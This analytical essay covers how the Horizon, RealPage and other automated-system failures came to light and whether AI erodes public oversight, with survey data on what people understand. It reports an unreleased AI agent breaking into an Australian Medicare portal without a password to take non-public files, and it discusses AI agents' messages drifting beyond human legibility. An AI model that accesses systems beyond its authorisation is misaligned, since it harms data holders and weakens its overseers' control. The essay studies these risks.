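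Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the Horizon rollout started in 1999. A postmaster knew that she hadn't taken any money, but she couldn't show where the shortfall had come from. She had no way of knowing how many others had the same problem, and many postmasters later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them they were the only one. Fujitsu and the Post Office could have put the complaints together. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could produce false losses, and senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that it could.

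The courts repeated the error for years instead of correcting it. English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, writes that many defendants had a good chance of staying out of prison if they pleaded guilty to false accounting, but would probably be jailed if they were convicted of theft. Each guilty plea meant that the Post Office avoided a trial in which somebody might have examined the software.

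In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven postmasters, and postmasters led by Alan Bates formed an alliance. About 555 of them eventually sued the Post Office together. Knowing how the software worked then became essential, because the two sides disagreed about whether it could create a false shortfall. Computer experts for both sides studied Fujitsu's records of known errors, and a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, testified that staff could change branch accounts remotely. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause the shortfalls. The judge called the Post Office's denials "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat", as the Law Gazette reported.

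Even then, most of the convictions stood until 2024, when the broadcaster ITV dramatised the postmasters' campaign and public outrage led to a law clearing those convicted, according to Asian Trader. A determined reader could have learned most of what was in the drama years earlier, but the drama showed millions of people what had happened and who had done it. The correction is still incomplete. Britain's welfare department had also prosecuted about 100 postmasters, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department's review of those cases was still moving slowly in July 2026.

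### RealPage

The American company RealPage sells software that recommends what rent landlords should charge for each apartment. Older versions used conventional statistics, and newer ones use machine learning. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords were giving it confidential details of their leases, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. Neighbouring landlords with empty apartments would normally undercut each other, but these recommendations could let each hold out for a higher rent with less fear that the other would cut theirs.

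Tenants could not have known from a letter announcing a higher rent that software was involved, because rents also rise when housing is scarce. The journalist Heather Vogell made the connection in *Rent Going Up? One Company's Algorithm Could Be Why* (2022), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. She found a Seattle neighbourhood where ten property managers ran 70% of the apartments and all ten used RealPage's pricing software. RealPage had been fairly open with landlords about its influence. At an industry event, one of its executives had said of steep rent rises that he thought the software was "driving it".

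Tenants' lawyers began to sue within days of the article. The Justice Department's case depended largely on where the software's data came from. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' recent confidential data to recommend rents. The company admitted no wrongdoing.

How much harm the software did is uncertain. White House economists estimated in 2024 that it affected about a tenth of American rental homes and cost their tenants an average of $70 a month. The $70 figure depends on a model of what rents would have been without the software, and RealPage denies that it caused high rents.

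### The Medicare portal

The Australian case of June 2026 is the only one of the five that involves a current AI system. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing an unreleased agent without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body. It then turned to a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, where it made the server carry out its instructions without a password and retrieved public and non-public files.

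The breach did little direct harm. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the OpenAI agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). But nobody outside OpenAI noticed the breach. Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company found it while reviewing its records of past training, after learning that its agents had hacked another firm.

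By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had written up the incident. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an agency address for public tip-offs. Nobody at the agency read the message for almost 36 hours, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office did not hear of the breach for nine days. Albanese told the public on 23 September.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A review by the prime minister's department (PM&C), *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate. Outsiders established who had known what and when. ABC News obtained OpenAI's email, and a request from Senator Fatima Payman led the government to release almost 100 pages of messages.

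| Case | Type of system | How long it lasted | People affected | Who noticed first, and what they knew | What forced a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Strict rules; machine learning chose some of the checks | Mid-2000s to 2019 | Around 40,000 parents | Parents and a lawyer, who knew the outcomes for many families | Journalists, members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry |
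| Robodebt | Automated arithmetic | 2015 to 2019 | About 433,000 people | Recipients, who knew what they had earned | Cases in the Federal Court |
| Horizon | Accounting software | 1999 to the 2019 judgment; law clearing convictions in 2024 | About 1,000 people convicted, 10,000 eligible for compensation | Postmasters, who knew that they had not taken the money | A group lawsuit, then a television drama |
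| RealPage | Pricing software, partly machine learning | Start disputed; exposed in 2022, settlement proposed in 2025 | Tenants in perhaps a tenth of US rental homes | A journalist, who knew which landlords used it and whose data it drew on | Lawsuits by tenants and the government |
| Medicare portal | AI agent | 83 days until OpenAI told the government | No individual's records reached | OpenAI, which had records of what the agent did | OpenAI's own disclosure |

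### Why did it take so long?

The systems' complexity was probably not the main reason for the delays. If it were, Robodebt, the simplest system, should have been the easiest to stop. Its error was a division by 26, which anyone with irregular earnings could check on paper, yet the scheme survived for about three years after newspapers were full of complaints about it.

A second explanation is that those in charge disbelieved the victims or withheld information. This fits the two benefits scandals and Horizon much better, because insiders in each case knew of the problem long before it ended. Some Fujitsu employees knew about false losses by the end of 1999, and government lawyers in Australia gave their warning in 2014. In the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised in March 2017 that the office had acted wrongly towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate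 them. Her superiors set the advice aside, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020.

Complexity still mattered because it made the withheld information more important. Horizon's bugs were intermittent, so a postmaster could not simply repeat a transaction in court to show money disappearing, and she needed Fujitsu's error records. A Robodebt recipient could show the mistake with her own payslips, but she still had to find someone willing to act on it.

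Neither explanation covers every case. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019. Its judges could see how harsh the results were but thought the law left them no choice, so a parent could be believed and still lose. The tenants in the RealPage case did not know they had grounds for complaint, so they had made no claim for anyone to disbelieve.

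In the Medicare case, OpenAI withheld the information for at least 29 of the 83 days. It may not have known about the breach for the rest, up to 54 days. Its review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", far more than any staff could read as they happened. The agent's behaviour may have been easy enough to understand from the right record, but the company had to find that record first.

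### The failures that nobody found

All of this evidence comes from failures that somebody discovered, which biases it toward failures that people can detect without understanding the system. A person billed for money she does not owe has a strong reason to object, and can do so without knowing how the system produced the bill. The woman in the invented benefits agency, whose payments stopped because two databases disagreed about when she moved, got no bill and no figure to dispute. If nobody traces how the system reads addresses, her case will never reach an inquiry. The five cases show that people can expose some serious failures while knowing little about how the systems work, but not how many failures remain hidden because people lack that knowledge.

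Most of the systems were also much simpler than current AI. An accountant can check a division by 26, and with enough effort a programmer can find the lines of code that lose a payment. A machine learning model may have no single faulty line to find. The Dutch risk model is the most similar to the systems that agencies now use for scoring claims, and its treatment of nationality became known mainly because a regulator could demand documents. The Medicare breach is better evidence about current AI, but it is one case, with few direct consequences, and the only witness was the company responsible. The official PM&C review acknowledged this dependence, stating that AI developers have the "greatest visibility" of what their models do.

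### Who needed to know what

The victims supplied facts that no expert had, such as what they earned in a given fortnight or whether they had taken money from the till. They could do more with those facts if they knew that a computer was involved. Robodebt recipients and postmasters knew this and started the campaigns themselves, but RealPage's tenants did not know until a journalist discovered it.

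Journalists mostly had to show that many people had the same problem, and to name whoever was responsible. Computer Weekly did not have to explain Horizon's bugs in 2009, because seven people in different places telling the same unlikely story was already reason to doubt that all seven were thieves. Such reporting also gave readers a cue about whom to believe. Vogell needed to know a little more about how the system worked, because the harm she described depended on landlords' data going into the same software.

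Lawyers needed to know how a system worked only when the legal dispute depended on it. In the Robodebt cases, they had to show that a yearly average could not prove what someone earned in a fortnight. The Horizon trial was far more technical, but two teams of experts with access to Fujitsu's records were enough to settle a question that affected thousands of postmasters, who did not need to learn how the software worked.

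For auditors and other official investigators, independence and access to records mattered at least as much as technical skill. In 2012 the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to examine postmasters' complaints. Second Sight found faults in Horizon and complained that the Post Office was withholding files, and in 2015 the Post Office ended its contract. The Robodebt ombudsman relied heavily on what officials chose to tell him. By contrast, the royal commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It obtained the 2014 legal advice, but only after the scheme had ended.

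Investigators can also look in the wrong place. Before the Medicare breach, Australia's national auditor found serious weaknesses in how the agency behind the portal protected clients' privacy and handled data breach notifications, as IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports. But the audit concerned clients' personal information, and the agent got in through a statistics site.

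Legislators needed to know the outcomes and who was responsible, and they had powers that the others lacked. Omtzigt and Leijten could question ministers until documents appeared, and the British parliament could clear hundreds of people at once while the courts were clearing them case by case. But legislators had also helped cause some of the harm. The Dutch parliamentary committee blamed the tax office, ministers and the courts, but also parliament itself for passing a law that left little room for individual circumstances.

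In the older scandals, the hardest part was bringing together what these people knew, which often depended on luck. The Eindhoven parents had a lawyer who could compare their files because she was married to the owner of their childminding agency. The postmasters had Bates, who kept up the dispute for two decades when most people would have been exhausted. Tribunal members in Australia knew that income averaging was unlawful more than two years before the scheme ended, and lawyers might have learned this much sooner if a rule had required the members to publish such decisions.

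Australia now plans to make one of these connections compulsory. In November 2026 the government announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents rapidly or refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A duty to report would address the weeks OpenAI spent deciding whom to tell, but would do less about the earlier weeks, when the company may not have known there was anything to report.

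## Why might AI make the economy and the state harder to understand?

The people who exposed Robodebt, Horizon and the other failures rarely knew how the systems worked. They relied on facts about their own lives and, later, on insiders and records. If firms and agencies hand much more of their work to AI, insiders and records may become harder to find. Some of the ways this could happen are already visible, while others are only predicted.

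### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) gives three reasons why people cannot tell how an algorithm has classified them. A company or government may keep the algorithm secret, people may lack the technical skill to read it, or machine learning may work in a form and at a scale that even a skilled reader cannot follow. All three could apply at the invented benefits agency, where an AI system picks the 5,000 housing claims that investigators check each year.

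Suppose the welfare adviser suspects that the system flags people who have just moved. She asks which facts about a claim the system uses, and the company answers that the list is a trade secret. The agency adds, with some reason, that publishing it would show fraudsters what to hide. But keeping the list secret is a decision that a court or parliament can overrule.

If the adviser does get the code, it may run to several thousand lines that she can't read. A lack of skill is easier to remedy than it looks, because one willing programmer can read the code for every claimant.

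Then the programmer may not be able to explain the score either. If the agency used a scorecard that gave points for ten facts about a claim, she could read it in a minute. A machine learning model might use 200 facts and let the effect of each depend on the others. For example, a recent move might count against people only if they have also changed jobs. 200 facts form 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 / 2), before counting groups of three or more. She also can't look up the reasons in the model, because it contains only numbers that training adjusted until the scores fitted past cases.

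She can still learn something without reading the model by taking the claim of the woman who moved, making the two recorded moving dates agree, and scoring it again. If the score falls from 90 to 40, the mismatched dates explain much of the original score. Defenders of automation rightly point out that nobody can run this test on a human official. A clerk who picked the same file may not remember why, or may give a flattering reason, and he can't look at the file again as if for the first time. An AI system can log every score, and testers can run ten thousand made-up claims through it overnight. But this helps outsiders only if the agency keeps the logs and the old versions of the model, and lets someone independent use them.

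### Figures that drift from what people care about

Burrell's distinctions apply to one system at a time. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (not the Christiano of *Deliberative Systems*) described how a whole society could go wrong even if each system did what its owners asked.

Machine learning is good at optimizing for goals that people can measure, because it tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well. Much of what people care about is hard to measure, so they use a stand-in, such as the number of reported crimes for the amount of crime. At first, both fall together, but a more powerful search then finds ways to lower only the number of reports, such as discouraging victims from reporting. People notice and fix the measure, and the search finds another gap. Christiano worries that after many rounds, the systems become too complicated for people to see which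 measures have failed. People then use further AI systems to check, but those also optimize for something measurable, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Suppose the benefits agency pays its supplier for every claim that ends after a check. Last year 1,000 claims ended, all because investigators found something wrong. The agency also closes a claim if the household doesn't answer its letters, and the retrained system learns to pick such households. This year 1,600 claims end, 800 because investigators found something wrong and 800 because people hadn't opened their letters. The annual report shows a 60% improvement, although the system found fewer bad claims than last year.

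In this case, the published outcomes would mislead citizens, which threatens oversight more than an unreadable model does. Citizens can often manage without knowing how a system works if they know its outcomes.

People manipulated measures to meet targets long before they had AI to help. In 2014 inspectors found that police in England and Wales had failed to record about a fifth of the crimes reported to them, and a parliamentary committee partly blamed numerical targets. The companies that review treatment requests in Medicare's WISeR pilot have a similar incentive because they earn a share of the savings, although nobody has shown that their software learned to exploit it. The claim that AI will make the problem too fast and too intricate for people to correct is still a forecast. Christiano himself thought that people would probably solve enough of the technical problem to avoid a catastrophe.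 In the benefits agency, an auditor could expose the trick by counting something the supplier isn't paid for, such as how many households reapply successfully within three months, but she would first have to think of that measure.

### Fewer people who could object

There may be fewer auditors and officials. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people to run them. Citizens visibly influence the economy and the state by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence, because governments depend on their taxes, on soldiers who might refuse orders, and on officials who use judgment when applying rules.

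On this account, AI weakens that influence without a plot or sudden seizure of power. Firms and states that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't, so each has a reason to give AI more control. As governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, they have less reason to care what citizens want. Companies that gain from the change can spend money to shape laws and public opinion in its favour. Citizens would also find government harder to follow. They can question a human official, but an AI system's reasoning may be too complex for people to review without help from more AI. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret could become just as hard to follow.

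At the benefits agency, perhaps 80 officials used to read claims, and any of them might have noticed that the people in trouble had all just moved. One might have told a manager or, if the manager did nothing, a newspaper. If software replaces 70 of them, the remaining ten see only the cases it sends them. The former Fujitsu engineer's testimony showed that insiders mattered in the older scandals, though officials ignored some of their warnings. Staff losses on this scale are mostly a forecast, since few firms have so far cut jobs because of AI.

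An economist might object that nobody understands the economy now. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) pointed out that when the price of tin rises, thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. People have benefited from markets that none of them could explain, so perhaps they could also benefit from an economy run by AI.

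Kulveit and colleagues answer Hayek's point with an example about coffee. A customer can buy a cup without understanding the farmers, shippers and baristas behind it, but only because she has money, and most people have money because their work is useful to somebody. About 60% of national income in the United States goes to labour. If AI did the work, prices might coordinate production as well as ever, but only for people who still had money to spend. Hayek's point is also weaker for the state. Someone whose housing payment stops can't go to a second benefits agency the way a customer can try another café.

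*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, self-described rough notes on the paper, disputes the economic steps in its argument. It accepts that wages would disappear but points out that some people would still own the capital and receive its income. If AI systems somehow earned wages, competition between easily copied systems might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. The critic therefore expects power to concentrate among a few owners, executives and officials, and guesses that this is about ten times as likely as every human losing power to AI that works as intended.

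This is a fairly convincing reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. It is less reassuring about democratic oversight, because most citizens would be shut out in either case. The critic also suggests that people can deal with a gradual problem as it appears, when they will understand it better. But they would have to notice it first, which is less likely if the published figures look good and fewer people work inside the institutions.

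### Too many decisions and unreadable messages

Automation also changes how many decisions an agency makes. Suppose the benefits agency uses AI to reassess all 100,000 households every month, or 1.2 million decisions a year. Reviewing each one carefully for ten minutes would take 200,000 hours, the work of about 120 full-time staff. If the agency has ten reviewers, an official still approves every decision, so the procedure looks unchanged on paper, but each review can last only about 50 seconds.

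Auditors can cope with this volume much better than reviewers can. A random sample of 1,000 decisions lets them estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, whether the agency makes a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million. Citizens can therefore still learn about outcomes when volume is high, provided that somebody draws the sample and checks it properly. But a sample of this size will probably miss rare faults. If one decision in 5,000 goes wrong in a particular way, the sample has only about an 18% chance of including such a case, even though the fault produces 240 wrong decisions a year.

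Speed is a separate problem, and it predates the current generation of AI. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, while automated systems did much of the trading. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and some economists disputed it. Human investigators have thus already failed to keep up with both speed and volume, though only in particular places. OpenAI's late discovery of its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal is a more recent case.

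AI agents also increasingly deal with one another. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn of communication between agents that drifts "beyond human legibility". This could happen because developers train agents to finish tasks, so agents will tend to adopt a shorthand if it helps them finish sooner, unless somebody requires them to use plain language.

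In a small laboratory experiment in 2017, researchers at Facebook had two programs practise bargaining with each other over hats, balls and books. When both programs kept learning, their messages drifted away from English, and the researchers prevented this by letting only one of them keep learning. Those programs were far simpler than today's agents, and they could drift because nothing in their training penalised it. Unreadable messages between AI agents in public agencies are a forecast, though one with a plausible cause.

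A single organisation that runs all its agents can require readable messages and keep transcripts. Reid and colleagues stress that this control weakens once agents from several organisations interact. Suppose the agency's agent asks a letting company's agent when the woman moved, that agent asks a third one at a data broker, and a wrong date comes back. Each organisation may have a record of its own part, but none can explain the mistake, so the woman may be unable to find out how it happened or who was responsible.

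### Experts who cannot explain their own work

Even if the welfare adviser finally reaches the company's engineer and asks how the system reads addresses, the engineer may not know, because an AI system wrote that part of the code.

In *Epistemological Debt*, Ginac (2026) defines the debt as the share of a system's behaviour that no one who maintains it can currently explain. A newcomer can add to it by accepting AI-written changes without working out how the system fits together. An experienced engineer can add to it even while her own knowledge stays intact. In Ginac's example, an engineer built the part of a payment service that retries failed payments, along with a check that stops the same payment from going through twice. Over six months she approves a series of AI-written changes, all of which pass their tests. Then customers start to see double charges. Because she knows the old system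 so well, she goes straight to her check, but it is working correctly. The fault is in one of the changes, which gave every retry a new identification number, so the check treats each retry as a new payment.

Ginac, an executive at a company that makes software for managing staff skills, invented this example and ran no study. An experiment he cites, by Shen and Tamkin (2026), supports his account of the newcomer. It found that developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding faults. Nobody has yet measured whether experienced engineers lose track of their own systems in the way he describes.

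His real-world case, Amazon, is inconclusive. The company reported in 2024 that its developers had accepted 79% of one AI agent's code reviews without further changes. That would be good news if the code was right and the developers knew why. After outages in March 2026, Amazon said that AI-written code had caused none of them, and that in one case an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Ginac notes that people can argue over who wrote the code without establishing whether anyone understood it.

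Researchers face a similar problem, even in a field where explaining things is much of the job. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can and cannot do efficiently, adopted new rules for the 2027 meeting. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says it did so because AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve major open problems they do not understand. The committee worried about speakers who could not answer basic questions about their own results.

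Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but they are expected to disclose it. Each author can submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Every paper also needs a 20 to 30 minute video in which an author personally explains the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC lists 1,665. These numbers show that submissions have increased, but not how many authors lack the necessary expertise. The only evidence on that is the judgment of the committee's 99 members, who know the field well and had seen submissions to similar conferences rise by half or more.

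Citizens depend on experts to understand things for them, so it matters to citizens whether experts do. Elizabeth Anderson advised lay people to watch how an expert responds to criticism, and the STOC video is much the same test, which experts set for one another. A proof can be correct even if its author can't explain it. A benefits system may likewise work well without anyone knowing why, but when it fails, somebody has to understand it well enough to find the fault.

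### Will institutions slow the change?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. In medicine, for example, they say AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The gloomier forecasts assume that AI spreads through society about as fast as it improves. Two of the three argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI spreads slowly where safety is at stake, partly because complex models that people can't easily interpret are hard to test for every situation that might arise.

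If so, opacity partly limits its own spread, since a hospital will hesitate to use what it can't check. Surveys of firms have so far found modest delegation to AI, which fits this view. STOC also offers some support, because its committee anticipated a problem and changed the rules before the next meeting.

A benefits agency is under less pressure to be careful than a hospital. When its system fails, the harm falls on claimants, who can't switch to another agency, while the savings appear in its own budget. Kapoor and colleagues call institutions a source of stability that needs serious reform. Slow adoption gives a legislature time to demand logs, audits and staff who understand the systems they run, but an agency that takes ten years to automate can still end up with a system that nobody there can explain.

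### Does success breed distrust?

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, predict "failure by success". AI makes public services faster and cheaper, and people approve. As governments use more of it, they lose the staff who could check the system or take over from it. Citizens eventually learn what they have given up, and trust falls.

To test parts of this, researchers ran a survey experiment with about 1,200 people in Britain, after publicly registering their predictions. Each participant read three short descriptions of how government might work, covering tax, welfare and bail decisions, and was randomly assigned one of five versions of each. In one version officials did the work, and in another AI did it with clear benefits. The other three described the same benefits, but each added a different drawback: the state could no longer manage without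 the AI, its decisions were hard to challenge, or nobody could see how it reached them. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of having lost control from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but the state depends on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
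| AI with benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but nobody can see how it decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Beneficial AI raised trust by half a point but also made people feel slightly less in control. Mentioning any of the drawbacks lowered trust below the level for human officials and raised the sense of lost control by more than a point. Between 66% and 71% of participants who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

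The gain in trust from beneficial AI may reflect faster service more than the AI itself, because the version with human officials described delays and mistakes. In the welfare scenario alone, loss of control rose by only 0.23 points, which could be due to chance.

Reading about the drawbacks had large effects, but the descriptions were blunt. One called the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Wuttke and colleagues also did not test a version in which human officials were equally secretive or hard to challenge, so it is unclear how much people were reacting to AI and how much to unaccountable government. They did not follow anyone over time either. They showed that people react badly when they read about the drawbacks, but this is only one step in the predicted process, and the rest is still a forecast.

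The experiment also measured how much control participants felt they had, not how well they understood the systems, and the two can move in opposite directions. Some participants read that a manufacturer refused to disclose how its system worked. They learned something true about the imagined government, including whom to blame, but felt less in control than those who read only about the benefits.

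## How much do people understand now, and is it falling?

Nobody has tracked what citizens know about automated government for long enough to say whether they know less than they used to. Pollsters have tested people's knowledge of science and politics for decades, but even with good data, a loss of understanding is hard to establish.

### Science quizzes since the 1980s

American pollsters have regularly asked people whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria. The question comes from a quiz that the National Science Foundation began using in the 1980s and later moved to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life. The quiz measures *science literacy*, or tested knowledge of basic scientific facts and methods. European pollsters use some of the same questions. The table gives the share of people who answered correctly. The American figures come from the National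 Science Board's *Correct answers to individual factual knowledge questions* (2020), and the European Union figures come from the European Commission's *European citizens' knowledge and attitudes towards science and technology* (2025).

| Statement | US, 1988 | US, 2006 | US, 2018 | EU, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The continents have been moving for millions of years (true) | 80% | 80% | 79% | 84% |
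| The Earth goes around the Sun (true) | 73% | 76% | 72% | Not asked |
| Antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria (false) | 25% | 56% | 50% | 53% |
| Electrons are smaller than atoms (true) | 43% | 53% | 46% | Not asked |
| Lasers work by focusing sound waves (false) | 36% | 45% | 44% | 45% |
| Human beings developed from earlier species of animals (true) | 46% | 43% | 49% | 67% |

Americans' scores on most basic science questions have barely changed in thirty years. The question about antibiotics is the exception, perhaps because doctors spent the 1990s telling patients not to take them for colds. The average score on the nine trend questions rose from 59% in 1992 to 65% in 2014, a gain of about half a question, then fell to 62% in 2018, according to the National Science Board's *Correct answers to trend questions about basic scientific facts* (2020).

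These scores overstate what people know, because anyone can guess at a true-or-false statement. Asked whether antibiotics cure viral infections, 53% of EU citizens were right, 39% were wrong and 8% said they didn't know. If everyone who was wrong had guessed, about as many people would have guessed right, and only about 14% (53 − 39) would have known the answer. That figure is probably too low, since many people sincerely believe that antibiotics work on viruses, so the true figure is between 14% and 53%.

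The European results seem to show a recent decline. Between 2021 and 2024, wrong answers rose by 7 percentage points on antibiotics, 10 on lasers and 9 on whether natural cycles cause most climate change. But the European Commission advises caution, because pollsters in many countries had switched to online questionnaires during the pandemic. People who answer at home can look up the answers. The country figures suggest that the interview method matters a great deal. Within the EU, correct answers on antibiotics fell most in Portugal (31 points), Czechia (29), Belgium (28) and Ireland (21), and pollsters had completely changed the method in all four.

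The pattern of wrong answers also suggests that the change of method lowered the scores. Wrong answers rose by an average of almost 8 points on the quiz's seven false statements but only 2 points on its three true ones, as we would expect if people agree more readily with a statement when an interviewer reads it to them. The change of method can't explain everything, since Sweden and Finland also changed theirs and did better on climate change. But the results are still weak evidence that Europeans know less science than they used to.

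Jon Miller, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, measures scientific literacy with a pass mark instead of an average. Miller (2016), in *Civic Scientific Literacy in the United States in 2016*, counts people as literate if they know enough basic science to follow the science pages of the *New York Times*. About 10% of American adults passed in 1988, and 28% passed in both 2008 and 2016. *Citizen attitudes toward science and technology, 1957–2020* puts the share at one in three. The level depends heavily on where Miller sets the pass mark. Rothman (1989) reported that when Miller announced his results in January 1989, he put the share at about one in 20, half the 10% that his later series gives for 1988.

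College science courses were the best predictor of passing that Miller measured. In 2016, 10% of people with no such courses passed, compared with 40% of those with one to three and 62% of those with four or more. Much of the long rise is therefore probably due to the growing number of Americans who went to college, and Miller suspects that the rise stopped partly because that growth slowed.

Someone can know about electrons without knowing who runs the benefits system. Newer questions that test whether people understand scientific methods are more useful for oversight. In one example, a scientist gives ear drops to people with ear infections, and two weeks later all of them have recovered. Respondents have to say how she could improve the test. According to NCSES's *Public Familiarity with Science and Technology Research Processes*, a report from the US government's science statistics agency,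 60% of American adults recognised in 2020 that she needed a second group who got no drops. The same reasoning would lead a citizen to ask how the invented benefits agency's AI system compares with random checks.

### Do people know who is in charge?

Political quizzes come closer to measuring whether people know who is responsible for what, because their questions are often about who holds an office or what an institution does. Delli Carpini and Keeter (1996), in *What Americans Know About Politics and Why It Matters*, analysed decades of these quizzes and found Americans no more or less informed than half a century earlier. In 1945, 43% could name neither of their senators, compared with 45% in 1989. The share who could name the vice president rose slightly, from 67% in 1952 to 74% in 1989.

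Americans had much more schooling by 1989, so we might have expected larger gains. Delli Carpini (1991) found in *Stability and Change in the U.S. Public's Knowledge of Politics* that, after controlling for education, knowledge appeared to have fallen on most of the questions. This can happen even while the average stays about level. As an invented example, suppose 30% of people once finished high school and scored 80% on a quiz, while everyone else scored 40%, for an average of 52%. Forty years later, 60% finish high school, but they score 70% and everyone else scores 30%. Both groups' scores have fallen by 10 points, but the average has risen to 54%.

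This could mean that schools had become worse at teaching politics. It could also mean that high school graduates were unusually curious or well connected when few people finished, and became more typical as their numbers grew. In that case, each group's score could fall without any individual knowing less than she would have before.

More recent results go up and down. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Constitution Day Survey 2025* found that 70% of Americans could name all three branches of their government, up from 65% a year earlier. The center reported that a third could not in 2026. Knowing the branches helps someone who wants to complain about an automated decision choose between writing to her representative, appealing to the agency and going to court, but it doesn't help her find out which office bought the system.

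### Who has heard of AI, and who notices it?

Most people have at least heard of AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) and found that, typically, 34% of adults had heard a lot about it, 47% a little and 14% nothing. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (2025), Dreksler, Law and colleagues reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and concluded that awareness was rising steadily but remained uneven. In March 2023, only 58% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT, according to NCSES's *Public Perceptions of Science and Technology*.

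Many people don't notice when they are using AI. In late 2024 Gallup asked Americans about six common types of product that use AI, including navigation apps, weather apps and streaming services. Almost everyone had used at least one in the past week, but 64% did not realise they had used AI. Pew tested a similar skill in December 2022 by asking people to identify AI in six everyday situations, such as an email service sorting messages into a spam folder. Only 30% got all six right.

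For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 American adults whether AI could already do each of 16 things. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the results. Most people knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and even fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. Overall, 24% of people got at least 12 answers right, 61% got 8 to 11, and 15% got fewer than 8.

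The label "moderate" is generous, because a moderate score on its own is weak evidence that someone knows much about AI. If each of the 16 questions had two possible answers, that AI can or can't yet do something, a person guessing at random would have a 56% chance of landing in the moderate group and a 4% chance of landing in the high one. The public clearly did better than that.

The answers to such a quiz also change quickly. Bryson Gillette counted running a successful company among the things AI could not do in autumn 2025. Someone who learns the right answers one year may fail the same quiz a few years later, even if they remember everything they learned.

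### Do people know that public bodies use AI on them?

The oldest useful figures come from a British survey for the RSA, a charity that promotes public involvement in decisions about technology. YouGov questioned 2,074 adults in April 2018 for the RSA's report *Democratising decisions about technology*. The survey found that 32% knew that organisations used AI to make decisions, 14% knew about automated decisions in workplaces and 9% knew about them in criminal justice. It predates ChatGPT by more than four years, so its figures are useful only as a baseline.

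A larger British survey from late 2024 suggests that awareness of AI now varies widely by use. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) that 93% of people had heard of driverless cars and 90% had heard of police using facial recognition. Only 18% had heard of AI assessing people's eligibility for welfare benefits. Hardly anyone in Britain had ridden in a driverless car, while the welfare department was already using a model to screen requests for benefit advances. People know about the uses they see in the news or on the street, which don't include scores in a benefits office's files.

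The 9% and 90% figures can't be compared directly because the two surveys asked about different things. One asked about "facial recognition", a single visible tool, and the other about "automated decision systems", a phrase that many people would not recognise even if they knew of an example. The difference therefore doesn't show that ten times as many people now understand AI in criminal justice.

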